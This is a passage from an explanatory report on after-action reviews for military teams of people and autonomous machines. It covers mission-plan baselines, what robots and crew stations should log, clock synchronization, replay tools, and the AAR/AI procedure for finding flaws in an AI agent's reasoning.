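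| Team | Gunnery score | In regular use for human crews; tried with robotic vehicles at Fort Benning and Fort Carson |
| Team | Situation awareness, workload and resilience, from the team's interactions | Proposed by Huang and colleagues |

The best-established measure in the table thus mixes everyone's performance together. Until the other measures have been tested more, a team would do better to use a few simple times and counts than a long list of untested scales.

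### What the people have to know

A standard for the machine also implies one for the people who work with it. If a robot is supposed to ask for help, somebody has to recognize the request and know how to answer. A *training needs analysis* is a study of what a job demands and what the people doing it still have to learn. Anania and colleagues, at the Navy's training-systems center in Orlando, began one for teams of people and machines, drawing on existing research without running an experiment of their own.

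They argue that working with machines changes the knowledge, skills and attitudes a team needs, and they group the changes under communication, trust and workload. For communication, human crew members can rely on tone of voice and a shared understanding of their roles, while an operator working with a machine has to know where it displays its data, which modes it has and which one it is in. For trust, the operator needs to check the machine's output well enough to adjust how much to rely on it. For workload, the operator has to hand tasks over and take them back as the mission gets busier or quieter.

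Taking a task back from the machine may be the hardest part. Anania and colleagues cite a 1983 warning by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied automation, that when an automatic system fails, people need the skills it had taken over, often when the situation is at its worst. A driver who lets the robot steer itself all month gets little practice for the ravine where its automatic steering fails.

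For a review, this suggests some additions to the usual checklist:

- Did the operator know which mode the machine was in, and what it would do next?
- Did the operator have time to watch it, given everything else there was to do?
- When the operator took over, was that person still able to do the task by hand?
- If the machine made an error, did anyone have the information needed to notice?

The facilitator has to prepare too. Anania and colleagues say that an instructor who doesn't understand the machine's actions can't give the diagnostic feedback that trainees learn from. A facilitator who first hears of the lost-link setting during the review will struggle to lead a discussion about it.

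Relying on training to fix every problem is risky. Anania and colleagues expect training to compensate for design limitations, and they report a Pentagon advisory board's warning that developers often build unmanned systems before anyone fully understands how forces will use them. A reviewer who has only a list of skills could treat every design fault as a lesson for the crew. At Fort Benning, the Army could have trained gunners to leave the weapon armed between targets so that it wouldn't jump. Disabling the troublesome mode was the better remedy because the gunners' habit of disarming the weapon was safe.

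### A plan that software can read

Commanders already put much of what they expect into a mission plan. In September 2026, the U.S. Navy tested a way to give such a plan directly to an autonomous aircraft. The test was part of Gray Flag, an annual test event at Point Mugu, California. Seapower Magazine's *EXERCISE Gray Flag* (2026) reports that the event is meant to expose integration problems before aviators encounter them on deployment.

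*Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes how planners used the Navy's existing planning system to set an autonomous aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations. New software called Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP) translated these into a format the aircraft could use. The aircraft, an MQ-20 Avenger jet drone made by General Atomics, then flew its part of the mission on September 10. In *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026), Capt. Todd Keith, the program manager, says the trial connected the way operators plan today with the way autonomous aircraft will carry out their missions.

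A plan in this form could also serve as the baseline for the review. Before the pilots met to debrief, a program could compare the plan with the aircraft's log and list every difference, such as a late arrival or a crossed boundary. This is an inference, since the sources come close to the idea but don't state it. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Selected by U.S. Navy PMA-281 for Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning* (2026) announced the project in April under a longer name that ended in "and Debrief." The company promised to cover rules of engagement, decision thresholds for the AI and the debrief in the same planning framework. Ryan adds that the trial continued through a review of the results. Neither account describes the Navy comparing the log with the plan to judge the flight.

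Recording the decision thresholds would be especially useful. Suppose the software is set to report a contact as a threat only if it rates the probability that the contact is hostile at 90 percent or higher. If it doesn't report a contact it rated at 85 percent, it has followed its instructions. The pilots may still decide that 90 percent was too high, but they would be discussing a number that people chose and could change for the next flight.

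When the plan is converted into a file for the machine, the file may not match what the planners meant. A reviewer would need both the original plan and the converted file to find such an error.

The plan can also change in flight. According to General Atomics' own account, published in Seapower Magazine as *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), the MQ-20's software received the mission's objectives and constraints and adapted the plan in real time. If a reviewer compared the flight only with the final plan, the aircraft might appear to have done everything right because its own software had revised that plan during the flight. The baseline should therefore be the plan people approved, followed by each revision, with its time, its reason and whether a person accepted it.

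### A one-page sheet for a robotic scout

A small ground team without such planning software can do much the same on paper. In the following invented example, a crew sends a robotic scout vehicle to a hill two kilometers ahead to watch a road junction for an hour. The commander and an engineer who knows the robot write the sheet together. The sheet applies to daylight and dry ground, and its numbers are illustrative.

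| Subject | Expected behavior | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The robot runs version 4.2 with today's map | Driver checks both before departure; a mismatch stops the mission |
| Route | It drives itself to the hill | Arrives by 06:40, always within 50 m of the marked route |
| Slowing | It slows when dust or smoke blocks its sensors | Under 5 km/h within 3 seconds of visibility falling below 30 m |
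| Stopping | It stops for people in its path | Comes to rest at least 10 m away |
| Asking for help | If an obstacle blocks it for 60 seconds, it sends the driver a picture | Picture arrives within 5 seconds after that minute |
| Lost link | It waits, then returns to where it last had a signal | Starts back after 2 minutes, give or take 10 seconds |
| Taking over | Only the driver or commander may take control | Person announces it aloud; manual steering works within 1 second |
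| Detection | The software marks each vehicle at the junction | Within 3 seconds of a clear view, for at least 9 vehicles in 10 |
| Data link | The alert reaches the operator's screen | Within 2 seconds of the mark |
| Operator | The sensor operator confirms or rejects the alert | Within 10 seconds |
| Team | The commander reports confirmed vehicles to the platoon | Within 15 seconds of confirmation |

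The last four lines divide up a single standard: the platoon should hear about a vehicle within 30 seconds of its coming into clear view. Suppose one report takes 50 seconds. The software marked the vehicle at 2 seconds, the alert reached the screen at 4, the operator confirmed it at 36, and the commander reported it 14 seconds later. Only the operator exceeded the time allowed for a step, taking 32 seconds when the sheet allows 10.

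That alone doesn't mean the operator was slow. The log might show that three vehicles arrived together and that the operator spent about ten seconds on each. In that case, the team wrote the line for single vehicles. When several arrive at once, the team should either give the operator help or allow more time.

Missing a standard can also be the right thing to do. If the limit is 50 meters and the robot strays 70 meters from its route to get around a crater, the crew will probably be glad it did. The team should still leave the limit unchanged until the review is over. Otherwise people will adjust it to fit what happened, and nobody will discuss whether 50 meters was sensible.

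The engineer makes sure the numbers are realistic. If the robot can't detect a person in time to stop 10 meters away, the crew needs to know before the mission starts so they can lower its speed or keep it away from people.

One page of instructions cannot cover everything a robot might meet. A final line telling it to stop and alert the driver in any other situation is not a reliable fallback, because the software may not detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and stopping under fire in open ground could be the worst choice available. The commander has to decide in advance which kinds of surprise the robot may handle alone, and where a person should be watching closely enough to take over.

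## Recording the mission and replaying it

The times and distances on the robotic scout's sheet are of little use unless the team can find out afterwards when the robot slowed, stopped or sent its alert. People rarely remember such times to within a few seconds, and some events happen inside the software, where nobody can see them. So before the robot leaves, someone has to decide what it will record and what the crew's screens, controls and radios will record.

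### What the log should contain

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), like Shneiderman, proposes a flight data recorder for every robot. It would continuously store the robot's sensor inputs, the outputs to its motors and other moving parts, and relevant internal status. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) is a draft open standard for such a recorder. A mixed team needs to record more, because its review also has to cover the people and their radio link to the machine. The entries in this table are invented examples for the robotic scout.

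| What to record | Example | What it helps the review settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Camera and laser-scanner data from the climb | Whether the sensors could pick up the hazard |
| Detections, with confidence | "Vehicle, 0.62" at the junction | Whether the software registered it, and how strongly |
| Inferred state | "Path blocked"; the robot's estimate of its own position | Whether the software misread the situation |
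| Chosen and rejected actions | Waited; rejected a detour because of the slope | Whether the software had a better option |
| Control authority | "Driver, manual" from 06:31:10 | Who or what was steering |
| Commands | "Go to waypoint 4," with times sent and received | Whether the order arrived, and in what form |
| Operator inputs and screens | Driver pressed "stop" while the alert was showing | What the driver could have known |
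| Voice | "Taking over" | What people told each other |
| Positions | Both vehicles, with the estimated error | Who could see what |
| Link delay | 0.6 seconds from robot to screen | How old the operator's picture was |

A command and its result need separate entries in the log. In *γ-Scape* (2026), which describes a virtual world for household robots, a robot closed the door of a microwave oven. The log holds two commands to turn the door, by about 40 and 51 degrees, and a separate measurement showing that it ended up 0.19 degrees from fully shut. The commands alone would show only that the robot had tried to close it. The same records also show whether a person or the software issued the command.

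Confidence values matter most when the software is nearly undecided. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026) replays a two-entry log in which a robot reads the same gauge twice. The first reading is "normal," with a confidence of 0.82, and the second is "abnormal," with 0.77. The software flags the contradiction and changes its decision from monitoring the gauge to verifying it. Its combined estimate is 0.516 for normal and 0.484 for abnormal. A log that kept only the leading answer would contain the word "normal" and hide an almost even split. (The replay is a demonstration on a sample log and tells nothing about how well a working robot reads gauges.)

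Rejected actions are hard to record for some autonomous systems. A route planner that scores several paths and takes the best can store the scores of the paths it rejected. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering may never produce a list of alternatives, so the recorder can store only the inputs, the output and the version of the network. Engineers could run that version again on the same inputs, but only if the recorder kept them in full.

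Software faults in the Robotic Wingman program show why everyone's controls should be recorded. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2018), in *US Army Robotic Wingman Simulation*, report on a workshop that tested the vehicle's software in a simulator a few months before the crews went to Fort Benning. When the commander tried to edit a target's icon on the map while the gunner was engaging a different target, the software treated the edit as a command to aim, and the gun swung away during firing. In another fault, pressing certain buttons on the gunner's joystick made the robot drive forward. A gunner or driver who reviewed only their own station's records would see the movement but not the input that caused it.

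The program kept two main sets of records. The first came from the software that drove the robot and contained the robot's position, planned path, sensor feeds, driving commands and diagnostic messages. The second came from the crew's displays and contained nearly everything shown to the crew, along with the time and screen position of each press, swipe and release. The weapon data were in the first set but not the second, so a reviewer who wanted to know why the gun had moved needed both.

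Teams that record speech have to decide how much of it to keep. *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) describes an experiment with two remotely controlled robots in which software transcribed the operators' speech live and the researchers kept no audio. Keeping no audio protects the speakers and saves space, but it leaves no way to check a doubtful word later. In a military review, the findings may depend on whether a commander said "hold" or "go."

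### Every event or every second

A recorder can write an entry at fixed intervals or whenever something changes. Suppose the scout's software misidentifies a shadow as a person for 0.3 seconds, and the robot brakes. If the recorder samples the detections once a second, it has a 30 percent chance of recording the error. If it misses the error, the log shows that the robot braked but not why. A recorder that writes an entry at every change stores the beginning and end of the false detection.

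If the system records only changes, ten minutes without an entry may mean that nothing changed or that the recorder failed. A detection that flickers on and off can also produce hundreds of entries in a few seconds, possibly when the computer is already at its busiest.

A sensible recorder samples position, speed and link delay at a fixed rate, because these change all the time, and writes an entry for every detection, command, button press and change of control. It also writes a "heartbeat" every second, an entry that only proves the recorder was running. The recorder in *Robot Accident Investigation* periodically samples the robot's network connection, so it would miss a connection that failed and came back between two samples. A mixed team should therefore also log each loss and recovery as an event.

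### Aligning the clocks

A precise time is worth little if it comes from a clock that is wrong. In this invented example, the vehicle and the control station each log one event by their own clocks:

| | Machine detects hazard | Driver takes over | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 10.4 s | 10.9 s | Detection 0.5 s before the takeover |
| Vehicle's clock was 0.8 s slow | 11.2 s | 10.9 s | Detection 0.3 s after the takeover |

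On the first reading, the machine detected the hazard in time, and the team might ask why the driver didn't let it brake. On the second, the driver noticed the hazard before the machine did and was right to step in. The log would look equally orderly in both cases, but the team would draw opposite lessons about how far to trust the machine.

Even with correct clocks, the order of two events doesn't establish that one led to the other. If the clocks agreed but the alert took 0.6 seconds to cross the link, it would have reached the driver's screen at 11.0 seconds, a tenth of a second after the takeover. The driver would then have acted without the machine's help, even though its detection came first. The review therefore needs both the time of the detection and the time the alert appeared on the screen.

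Computers usually estimate the difference between two clocks by exchanging messages. The vehicle sends a message at time t1 by its own clock, and the station receives it at t2 by the station's clock. The station replies at t3, and the vehicle receives the reply at t4. The station's clock is then ahead by

((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

Suppose the vehicle's clock is 0.8 seconds slow and a message takes 0.1 seconds each way. The vehicle sends a message at 5.0 by its own clock, the station receives it and replies at 5.9 by the station's clock, and the vehicle receives the reply at 5.2 by its own clock. The formula gives (0.9 + 0.7) / 2, or 0.8 seconds, the correct offset.

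The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions. If the reply had taken 0.3 seconds, it would have arrived at 5.4, and the estimate would have been 0.7. The error is half the difference between the two delays. This could matter for robots because their video may crowd the link in one direction while only short commands travel in the other.

Clocks also drift. One that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains about 0.07 seconds in an hour and nearly 0.6 seconds in eight, enough to reverse the order of events half a second apart. A team that sets its clocks in the morning should check them again after the mission or, better, log the difference throughout. The experiment with two remotely controlled robots logged a median difference of 2.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 46, far too small to affect the example above. The differences may be much larger for a moving vehicle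 on a poor military radio link.

In 2018 the Wingman simulator had no common time source for its subsystems. Schaefer and colleagues planned to add a server using the Network Time Protocol, the standard method for synchronizing computer clocks, because inconsistent times would spoil any measurement of how fast the crew had worked. If a team discovers after a mission that it has no record of how far apart its clocks were, it can sometimes work out the difference from an event captured in both logs, such as a shot that appears in the vehicle's video and in the station's audio. Whoever corrects the times should keep the original ones in a separate column, and should write "order unknown" where the gap between two events is smaller than the possible clock error.

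Records that share a clock may still receive data at different rates, so *AgriSense* (2026), on a robot in a virtual greenhouse, keeps a record of how it matched the robot's estimated positions with its true ones. For a vehicle moving at 10 meters a second, pairing an estimated position with a true position from 0.2 seconds later makes a perfect estimate appear 2 meters off.

*γ-Scape* pairs each recorded action with the robot's preceding state and with camera images taken no later than that state. A replay for a review should follow the same rule. If it shows an image that arrived just after a decision, people will blame the machine for ignoring something it had not yet received.

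### Replay tools, from infantry simulators to robot crews

The Army began building software for reviews when its training moved into networked simulators, where every vehicle's movements already passed through a computer. According to the U.S. Army Research Institute, its first such tool, the Unit Performance Assessment System, collected these data in a database and turned them into maps and charts. Trainers could not start on the charts until the exercise ended, and they had to decide for themselves which ones to make. A successor, the Automated Training Analysis and Feedback System, prepared suggestions during the exercise so that they were ready when it ended.

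The Dismounted Infantry Virtual After Action Review System (DIVAARS) did the same for soldiers on foot, who are harder to follow because buildings hide them. In *Developing an After Action Review System for Virtual Dismounted Infantry Simulations*, Knerr, Lampton and colleagues describe a replay that the leader could pause, rewind or slow down. The leader could watch from directly above or from the viewpoint of any participant, including the enemy and civilians, and could remove the upper floors of a building to see inside. Colored lines traced each shot, and markers at fixed time intervals showed each soldier's path, speed and halts, so the leader could skip a quiet stretch without losing track of where each soldier had gone.

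Eighteen infantry soldiers tried the system at Fort Benning in September 2001, in squads that also included computer-controlled soldiers. All 18 agreed that the system made it easy to determine what had happened, and 83 percent agreed that it made it easy to determine why. The same percentage thought it was more effective than a review that used only discussion.

Ten of the 18 agreed that the system replayed communications effectively, although the recordings were rarely intelligible. The software could record only one audio channel, and the exercise used four. Knerr and colleagues attributed the good rating to a halo effect, in which people who like a product overall rate all its parts well. This casts doubt on the other answers. They cautioned that the ratings don't establish that the system improved training, and wrote that there was little evidence about which features of such tools contribute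 most to learning.

The Wingman researchers planned something similar for robots in 2018. Their design would replay a gunnery run on a satellite map showing the crew's vehicle, the robot, the direction of its turret and the targets. The review leader could switch to the view on the crew's displays and jump to set markers, such as the moment a target came up or fell.

Members of the same group later developed the Global After-Action Review Technology for mixed gunnery crews. Its open-source, web-based software takes in large sets of sensor data so that a crew can see them soon after a run. Soldiers see the mission from above, with statistics and overlays for planned paths, vehicle maneuvers and the use of each technology, as Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*.

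That last overlay could have helped at Fort Carson, where crews scored well while doing many tasks by hand. A leader could have compared a crew's score with a map of where it had switched off the automatic driving. But no published study appears to have tested the tool with users. Dallas and colleagues also object that such high-level pictures may miss how a robot behaves and decides, so they built their own Virtual Spectator Interface.

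The Army Research Laboratory's later Toolkit for Continuous Assessment of Teams, or T-CAT, can replay a mission afterwards or stream it again in nearly real time. According to Brewer, the software synchronizes what people and machines sensed, lets users add notes as events occur, and includes models that estimate the team's overall effectiveness. It is meant for scientists, engineers, subject experts and the participants.

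Notes made on the spot are an advantage because an observer may see something that no sensor records, such as a driver looking up from the screen at the wrong moment. The estimates of effectiveness need more caution because a model computes them, and a crew could easily mistake them for measurements like the others on the screen. Brewer's presentation gives no results from users, so the 2001 results from 18 soldiers remain better evidence about replay than anything published on either of these newer Army tools.

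### What a training center does now

Much of the Army's current practice relies on people typing reports. The Joint Pacific Multinational Readiness Center (JPMRC), which trains large units in Hawaii, Alaska and partner countries, uses a Data Assessment Tool built from ordinary Microsoft office software. Its original developer, Lt. Col. Daniel Bourke, describes the tool in an article for the Modern War Institute. An observer in the field fills in a digital form about an event such as a drone sighting, a fire mission or a friendly fire incident. Within seconds the report appears in the right chat channel and in a shared list, and charts of losses, artillery effectiveness or medical evacuation times update automatically.

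Bourke wrote the tool to replace many hours of staff work and to keep reviews from relying on opinion. The Army paid nothing extra for it, since every account holder already had the software. It had its first field trial in the Philippines, and the Army intends to make it the baseline for all its combat training centers.

The weak point is the connection, because observers often work in the jungle or the Arctic without internet access. For one exercise, helicopters carried communication towers into position. When nothing else works, the observer reads the report over the radio to an operator who types it in, so the time on the form may be minutes later than the event. That delay hardly matters for counting casualties over several days, but it would make the recorded time useless for deciding whether a driver or a robot reacted first.

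The tool also records only what an observer noticed and thought worth reporting. An observer can report that a robot stopped for two minutes, but not that its software had detected a person with a confidence of 0.4. Bourke describes work to connect the tool to Vantage, the Army's data platform, and to approved AI applications. Connecting it to the logs of autonomous vehicles would be a separate, larger job. Bourke, who developed the tool, describes it as a success but does not compare reviews that used it with reviews that did not.

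In *Reducing Manual Reconstruction in AAR*, a proposal for the 2026 MODSIM World conference, Mamula proposes software that would build a timeline from the data an exercise already produces. It would also report findings about movement and timing, indicate how good the data are, and compare the planned route with the actual one. The software would leave the source data unchanged, make every finding traceable to them, and leave the judgments to people. It would be deterministic, so the same data would always give the same result.

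This suits mixed teams well because a reviewer who doubts a finding could look up the entries behind it. But a repeatable result can still be wrong. Software that ignored the slow clock in the earlier example would put the detection before the takeover every time it ran. Mamula has no results yet, but plans to try the approach on one type of mission with one existing dataset, measuring how long reviewers take to prepare and how much their interpretations differ.

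### Choosing what to show

An overhead view is the natural way to explain a movement, because everyone can see that the robot turned left at the fork while the crew went right. But it also shows more than anyone knew at the time. A driver who ran into a hidden truck looks careless when the truck is plainly marked on the map.

A replay from the robot's point of view should show what its software registered. A simulator can draw the scene as it would look from the robot's position, as DIVAARS did for its participants. That is enough to check whether a human soldier was facing the right way, but it can mislead when the participant is a robot, because a truck may fill the picture while the software has labeled it a bush. The replay should therefore lay the software's detections, with their confidence, over the original image. It should also include the operator's screen, which may be the most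 important view in a dispute over a takeover.

A replay can also hide its own errors. In the Wingman simulator, the ground heights used by two programs differed by about 30 meters. The developers had fixed the robot to the surface so that it would not appear to float, which hid the difference until it began to affect how the gun aimed. A smooth, convincing animation is therefore poor evidence that the underlying positions are correct.

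A platoon's formal review is shorter than many missions, so it can't show everything. Knerr and colleagues thought replaying the whole exercise was unlikely to be the best way to understand it, and had leaders mark events to return to. *Visually Based Timeline Debrief Toolset for Team Training AAR* (Jensen, Harmon and colleagues) describes a Marine Corps tool designed around short playback clips of the main training points. *Developing a Post-Flight Debriefing Tool* (Hagl, Bertolone Lopez-serrano and colleagues) describes a tool that lets student pilots and instructors replay critical segments of a flight, with physiological data about the operator shown beside the flight data.

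The person who marks events may be busy. In the DIVAARS trial, that officer was also running the exercise. Clinger, Sipes and colleagues (2018), in *Automating the Training Feedback Paradigm with Intelligent After Action Review*, tried to automate part of this work for tank gunnery. One program detected a fixed set of spoken commands, and another analyzed video of the gun's breech. Together they could detect when a loader called "Up," meaning that the gun was ready, before the breech had closed. A third program searched for targets in the gunner's sight. Its most accurate version processed less than one video frame per second, and its fastest was poor at detecting small objects, a serious weakness when targets are far away.

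For a mixed team, software could mark every change of control, every departure from the plan and every order that a person canceled, all of which are simple to find in a log. These marks would not cover cases in which the machine overlooked something and nobody intervened, because such cases produce no log entry. A leader with a few minutes to spare could also replay one or two unmarked stretches of the recording, chosen at random.

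### Gaps, volume and secrecy

A lost radio link damages the record most when the only recorder is at the control station, because the record then stops just as the machine starts acting without supervision. A second recorder on the vehicle keeps recording, but the team has to recover the vehicle to read it.

With both recorders, the crew at Fort Benning could have learned why the icon on their map had stopped moving. If the robotic software had crashed, its heartbeat signal would have stopped. If the link had dropped, the vehicle's log would have continued, but the station's log would have stopped receiving data. If the system had lost track of its position, both logs would have continued but shown a frozen or doubtful position. A replay should show a gap where data is missing. Some software instead draws a straight line from the last known point to the next one, which can show a robot passing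 through a building.

Recordings can also be cut short or overwritten for ordinary reasons. In the Wingman simulator, the recording of the robot's data stopped automatically when the disk was nearly full, and Schaefer and colleagues wanted a new naming scheme for the scoring files so that one run would not overwrite another. Recorders in vehicles overwrite old data on purpose. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, an aircraft's recorder typically keeps the last 17 to 25 hours and a car's as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds may be enough for a crash, which stops the car, but not for a scout that took a wrong turn 20 minutes before anyone noticed.

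Video takes up most of the space. One high-definition color camera at 30 frames a second produces about 670 gigabytes an hour uncompressed, and perhaps 4 gigabytes after ordinary compression. A text log with a hundred 200-character entries a second takes only about 0.07 gigabytes an hour, so it should be the last thing a team cuts. People can review compressed video, but it may lack the detail that triggered a false detection, and software rerun on it may give a different result. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recordings that are ideally lossless, together with the robot's settings and the state of its control software over time. A team short of space could keep full-quality video for the minute around each marked event and compress the rest.

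Secrecy limits who may watch the replay. An armed robot's log can reveal how far its sensors reach and what its software fails to recognize, and a review may include allied soldiers or contractors who aren't permitted to see that information. One solution is to make a second version that keeps the order of events but omits the sensor data. This version should visibly mark each omission, or the group may conclude that the machine detected nothing when the detection was secret.

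### Who can open the log

The Wingman researchers had an advantage that other teams may lack, because the Army owns, designs and maintains the software that drove the robot. For the 2018 workshop, they could also use a new recording script that covered far more than the old one, which had stored only the robot's position and the state of its weapon. DCS Corporation made the crew's displays, but these wrote their log as a plain table that opens in any spreadsheet program. Even so, Schaefer and colleagues wanted better descriptions of what the files contained. A reader can't interpret a column of numbers headed "state" without knowing, for example, that 3 stands for "waiting for help."

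Buying autonomy from several companies could make a mission harder to reconstruct. One of the Air Force's uncrewed jets has switched programs in mid-flight. If two companies' programs flew the same sortie and each kept its log in a private format, the squadron would need both companies to reconstruct it, and each would be interpreting evidence about its own product. A buyer can guard against this with a contract that requires a documented format, the right to copy and keep the data, and a program that can still read old logs after an update.

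Some requirements of this kind exist outside military programs. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) quotes one under which robotic systems must record their operational and performance data and make them available to both the crew and ground support staff. This gives the people who worked with the robot access to the data, along with the engineers.

No comparable public rule for military autonomy seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* comes closest. It argues that the Pentagon should rate the combat readiness of the data for the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen, so that commanders know how much risk they are accepting when they send one out. This proposal concerns the data an aircraft has at the start of a mission more than the data it records during one. Col. Helfrich's statement that the ability to debrief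 is part of the weapon system is a useful start, but it doesn't specify which entries the log must contain, how closely the clocks must agree or how long the files must be kept.

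## Finding out why the machine acted as it did

With a complete log and synchronized clocks, a team can usually establish what its robot did. Working out why is harder, partly because people use "why" for two different questions. Suppose the robotic scout stops on its way up the hill. The crew can ask three things about it:

- What did the robot do? It braked at 06:31:10 and stood still for 90 seconds.
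- What in its inputs and program produced the stop? The software labeled a bush as a person, with a confidence of 0.62, and one of its rules stops the robot for any person it rates at 0.50 or higher.
- What would it have done otherwise? Without the false detection it might have driven on. It might also have stopped anyway, because the radio link dropped at the same moment and another rule makes the robot wait when that happens.

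The log is enough to show what a robot did, but finding out why also requires knowing the program's rules. The log can't show what the robot would have done under different conditions, so the team has to reason that out or rerun the software with the conditions changed. Suppose a robot stops near a bush on a hill because it has no reception there. A crew that skips this step might blame the bush and buy a better detector, and the robot could stop in the same place the next week because the hill would still have no reception.

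### During the mission or after it

While a robot is stopped, its crew often wants to know why. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of information that could help. *Display transparency* gives people a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. *Explainability* gives them the logic or reasoning behind an action after the fact. An icon that turns amber when the robot is waiting provides display transparency, and an account of which detection made it wait is an explanation.

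The committee argues that people can't absorb long explanations at busy moments, so most of these have to wait for a quiet period or the after-action review. It expects explanations in fast military operations to help mainly by improving people's mental models for next time.

The Air Force has a practical reason to agree. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in its acquisition office, told a conference on December 1, 2026 that operators already faced an overwhelming cognitive load. "I think we risk drowning people in the data," he said of future operations with uncrewed wingmen (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Past proposals have ranged from three to eight uncrewed jets for each crewed fighter, and a pilot in combat could hardly read a running commentary from each of eight jets. But Cropsey was talking about cockpit controls and did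 not say what should move to the debrief.

Operators also need some explanation while they are working with the machine, not only afterwards. In one experiment that the National Academies describe, adding an agent's reasoning to its display made operators 11 percent better at following it when it was right and 12 percent better at overruling it when it was wrong. Adding the agent's uncertainty improved these results by a further 2 percent and 14 percent, respectively. Knowing how uncertain a machine is seems to help people most when they should reject its advice.

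Researchers disagree about how much information crews need about a machine during a mission. Some argue that live information will become more important with machines that learn, because crews' mental models will keep going out of date. Others think crews will be too busy to evaluate a machine during a mission, so the information has to come in training and briefings beforehand or in the review afterwards. The committee left the question open and asked for research on specific kinds of operation. Until that research is done, it is reasonable to show the crew the machine's current action, next action and confidence level, and to leave the reasons for the debrief unless someone asks.

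### After-Action Review for AI

Researchers at Oregon State University turned the Army's review into a procedure for examining a machine's decisions. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, introduced it as After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI, and Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, describe it more fully. A facilitator leads one person, the assessor, who has to judge when to rely on an AI system. The assessor knows the subject but need not know anything about AI. The procedure has seven steps:

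1. The facilitator explains the situation and how the evaluation will work.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. The assessor answers, "What do you think should happen in the next round(s)?"
4. The assessor watches those rounds and describes what actually happened.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened, and only then sees the AI's own explanation.
6. The assessor decides whether to let the AI make such decisions on the assessor's behalf, and what to change in them.
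7. After the last decision, the assessor sums up what went well, what didn't, and what to do differently.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision or short run of decisions. The order matters because the assessor predicts the machine's action before seeing it, then gives a reason for the action before seeing the machine's explanation. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues write in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that they wanted people to second-guess the agent rather than passively go along with it. They did not test the effect of the predictions separately.

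The group came to this procedure after a disappointing experiment. In a simple strategy game, 124 people watched an agent make 14 decisions. Some saw maps of what the agent was attending to, some saw bars for the rewards it expected, and others saw both or neither. Only the people who saw both described the agent's workings significantly better than those who saw neither. In every group, how well people predicted the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to another and showed no sign of improving over the session. Even good explanations, on their own, evidently don't teach people very quickly how a machine behaves.

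For the later studies, the researchers built a game called Tug of War inside the commercial game StarCraft II. Two AI players each defend two bases, one in the upper lane and one in the lower lane. In each round they buy buildings that produce three types of soldiers, and each type beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. The soldiers then march and fight on their own. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player whose base has the lowest health loses.

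The agent under review chooses each purchase by looking two rounds ahead. One neural network ranks the purchases it could make, another predicts the state of the game after each purchase and the enemy's reply, and a third estimates the chance of winning from that state. The agent then picks the purchase with the best predicted outcome against a strong opponent. The possibilities form a branching *search tree*, and the explanation is a diagram of part of it.

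Eleven students who knew such games but had taken no AI classes tried the procedure first, stopping at every third round. Many said the questions kept their thinking organized, but one experienced player saw no need for them.

Several students read too much into the diagram. One felt "certain" that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base, but the agent looks only two rounds ahead and had no such long-term plan. Fighter pilots could easily make the same mistake in a debrief, since their human wingmen do have plans.

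In the second study, 11 students saw the tree with its predictions and 11 saw only the possible purchases and their scores. The scores-only version imitates a "model-free" agent, which rates its options without predicting what will follow. Both groups had the same agent, so any difference between them came from the explanation.

The students who saw the predictions made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the others. Students with only the scores objected to the strategy, for example by asking "Why didn't AI use all remaining resources?" Students with the predictions could also point out that the agent had predicted the wrong number of marines. This is a good reason for an autonomous system to log any predictions its software computes, since the crew can then compare them with the replay without knowing how to program.

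Among the 15 students who answered a questionnaire on workload, those who saw the predictions found the task more frustrating, though less mentally demanding. Of the 21 students whose screen recordings survived, 10 only scrolled and zoomed around the diagram that first appeared. About half the users of a debriefing tool may therefore never see details that they have to click to open.

### How many flaws people found

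These early studies had no control group. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) included one in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, a study of 65 people who had experience with strategy games but no training in AI. All of them watched the same game, predicted the agent's next purchases and saw the same explanations. The 33 people in the AAR/AI group also had to say why the agent had acted as it did and what they would change, and to finish one row of the diagram before starting the next. They could label each problem they found. The other 32 worked however they liked.

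Everyone looked for problems at two points in the game, where the agent's reasoning contained ten known flaws. In one flaw, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two new soldiers of the most expensive type, although the only building that could make them produced one per round. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent if it bought one marine and 0.1 percent if it bought two.

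The researchers scored people on two measures. *Precision* is the share of a person's reports that are right. *Recall* is the share of the existing flaws that the person finds. Suppose a machine has 10 flaws and a reviewer reports 8, of which 6 are real:

precision = 6 / 8 = 0.75

recall = 6 / 10 = 0.6

A reviewer needs both high precision and high recall. Reporting every line of the log as a flaw gives perfect recall, but almost all the reports are wrong, and the engineers will soon stop reading them. A reviewer who makes only one report, and is right, has perfect precision but misses nearly every flaw.

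| | With AAR/AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Average precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |
| Average recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |

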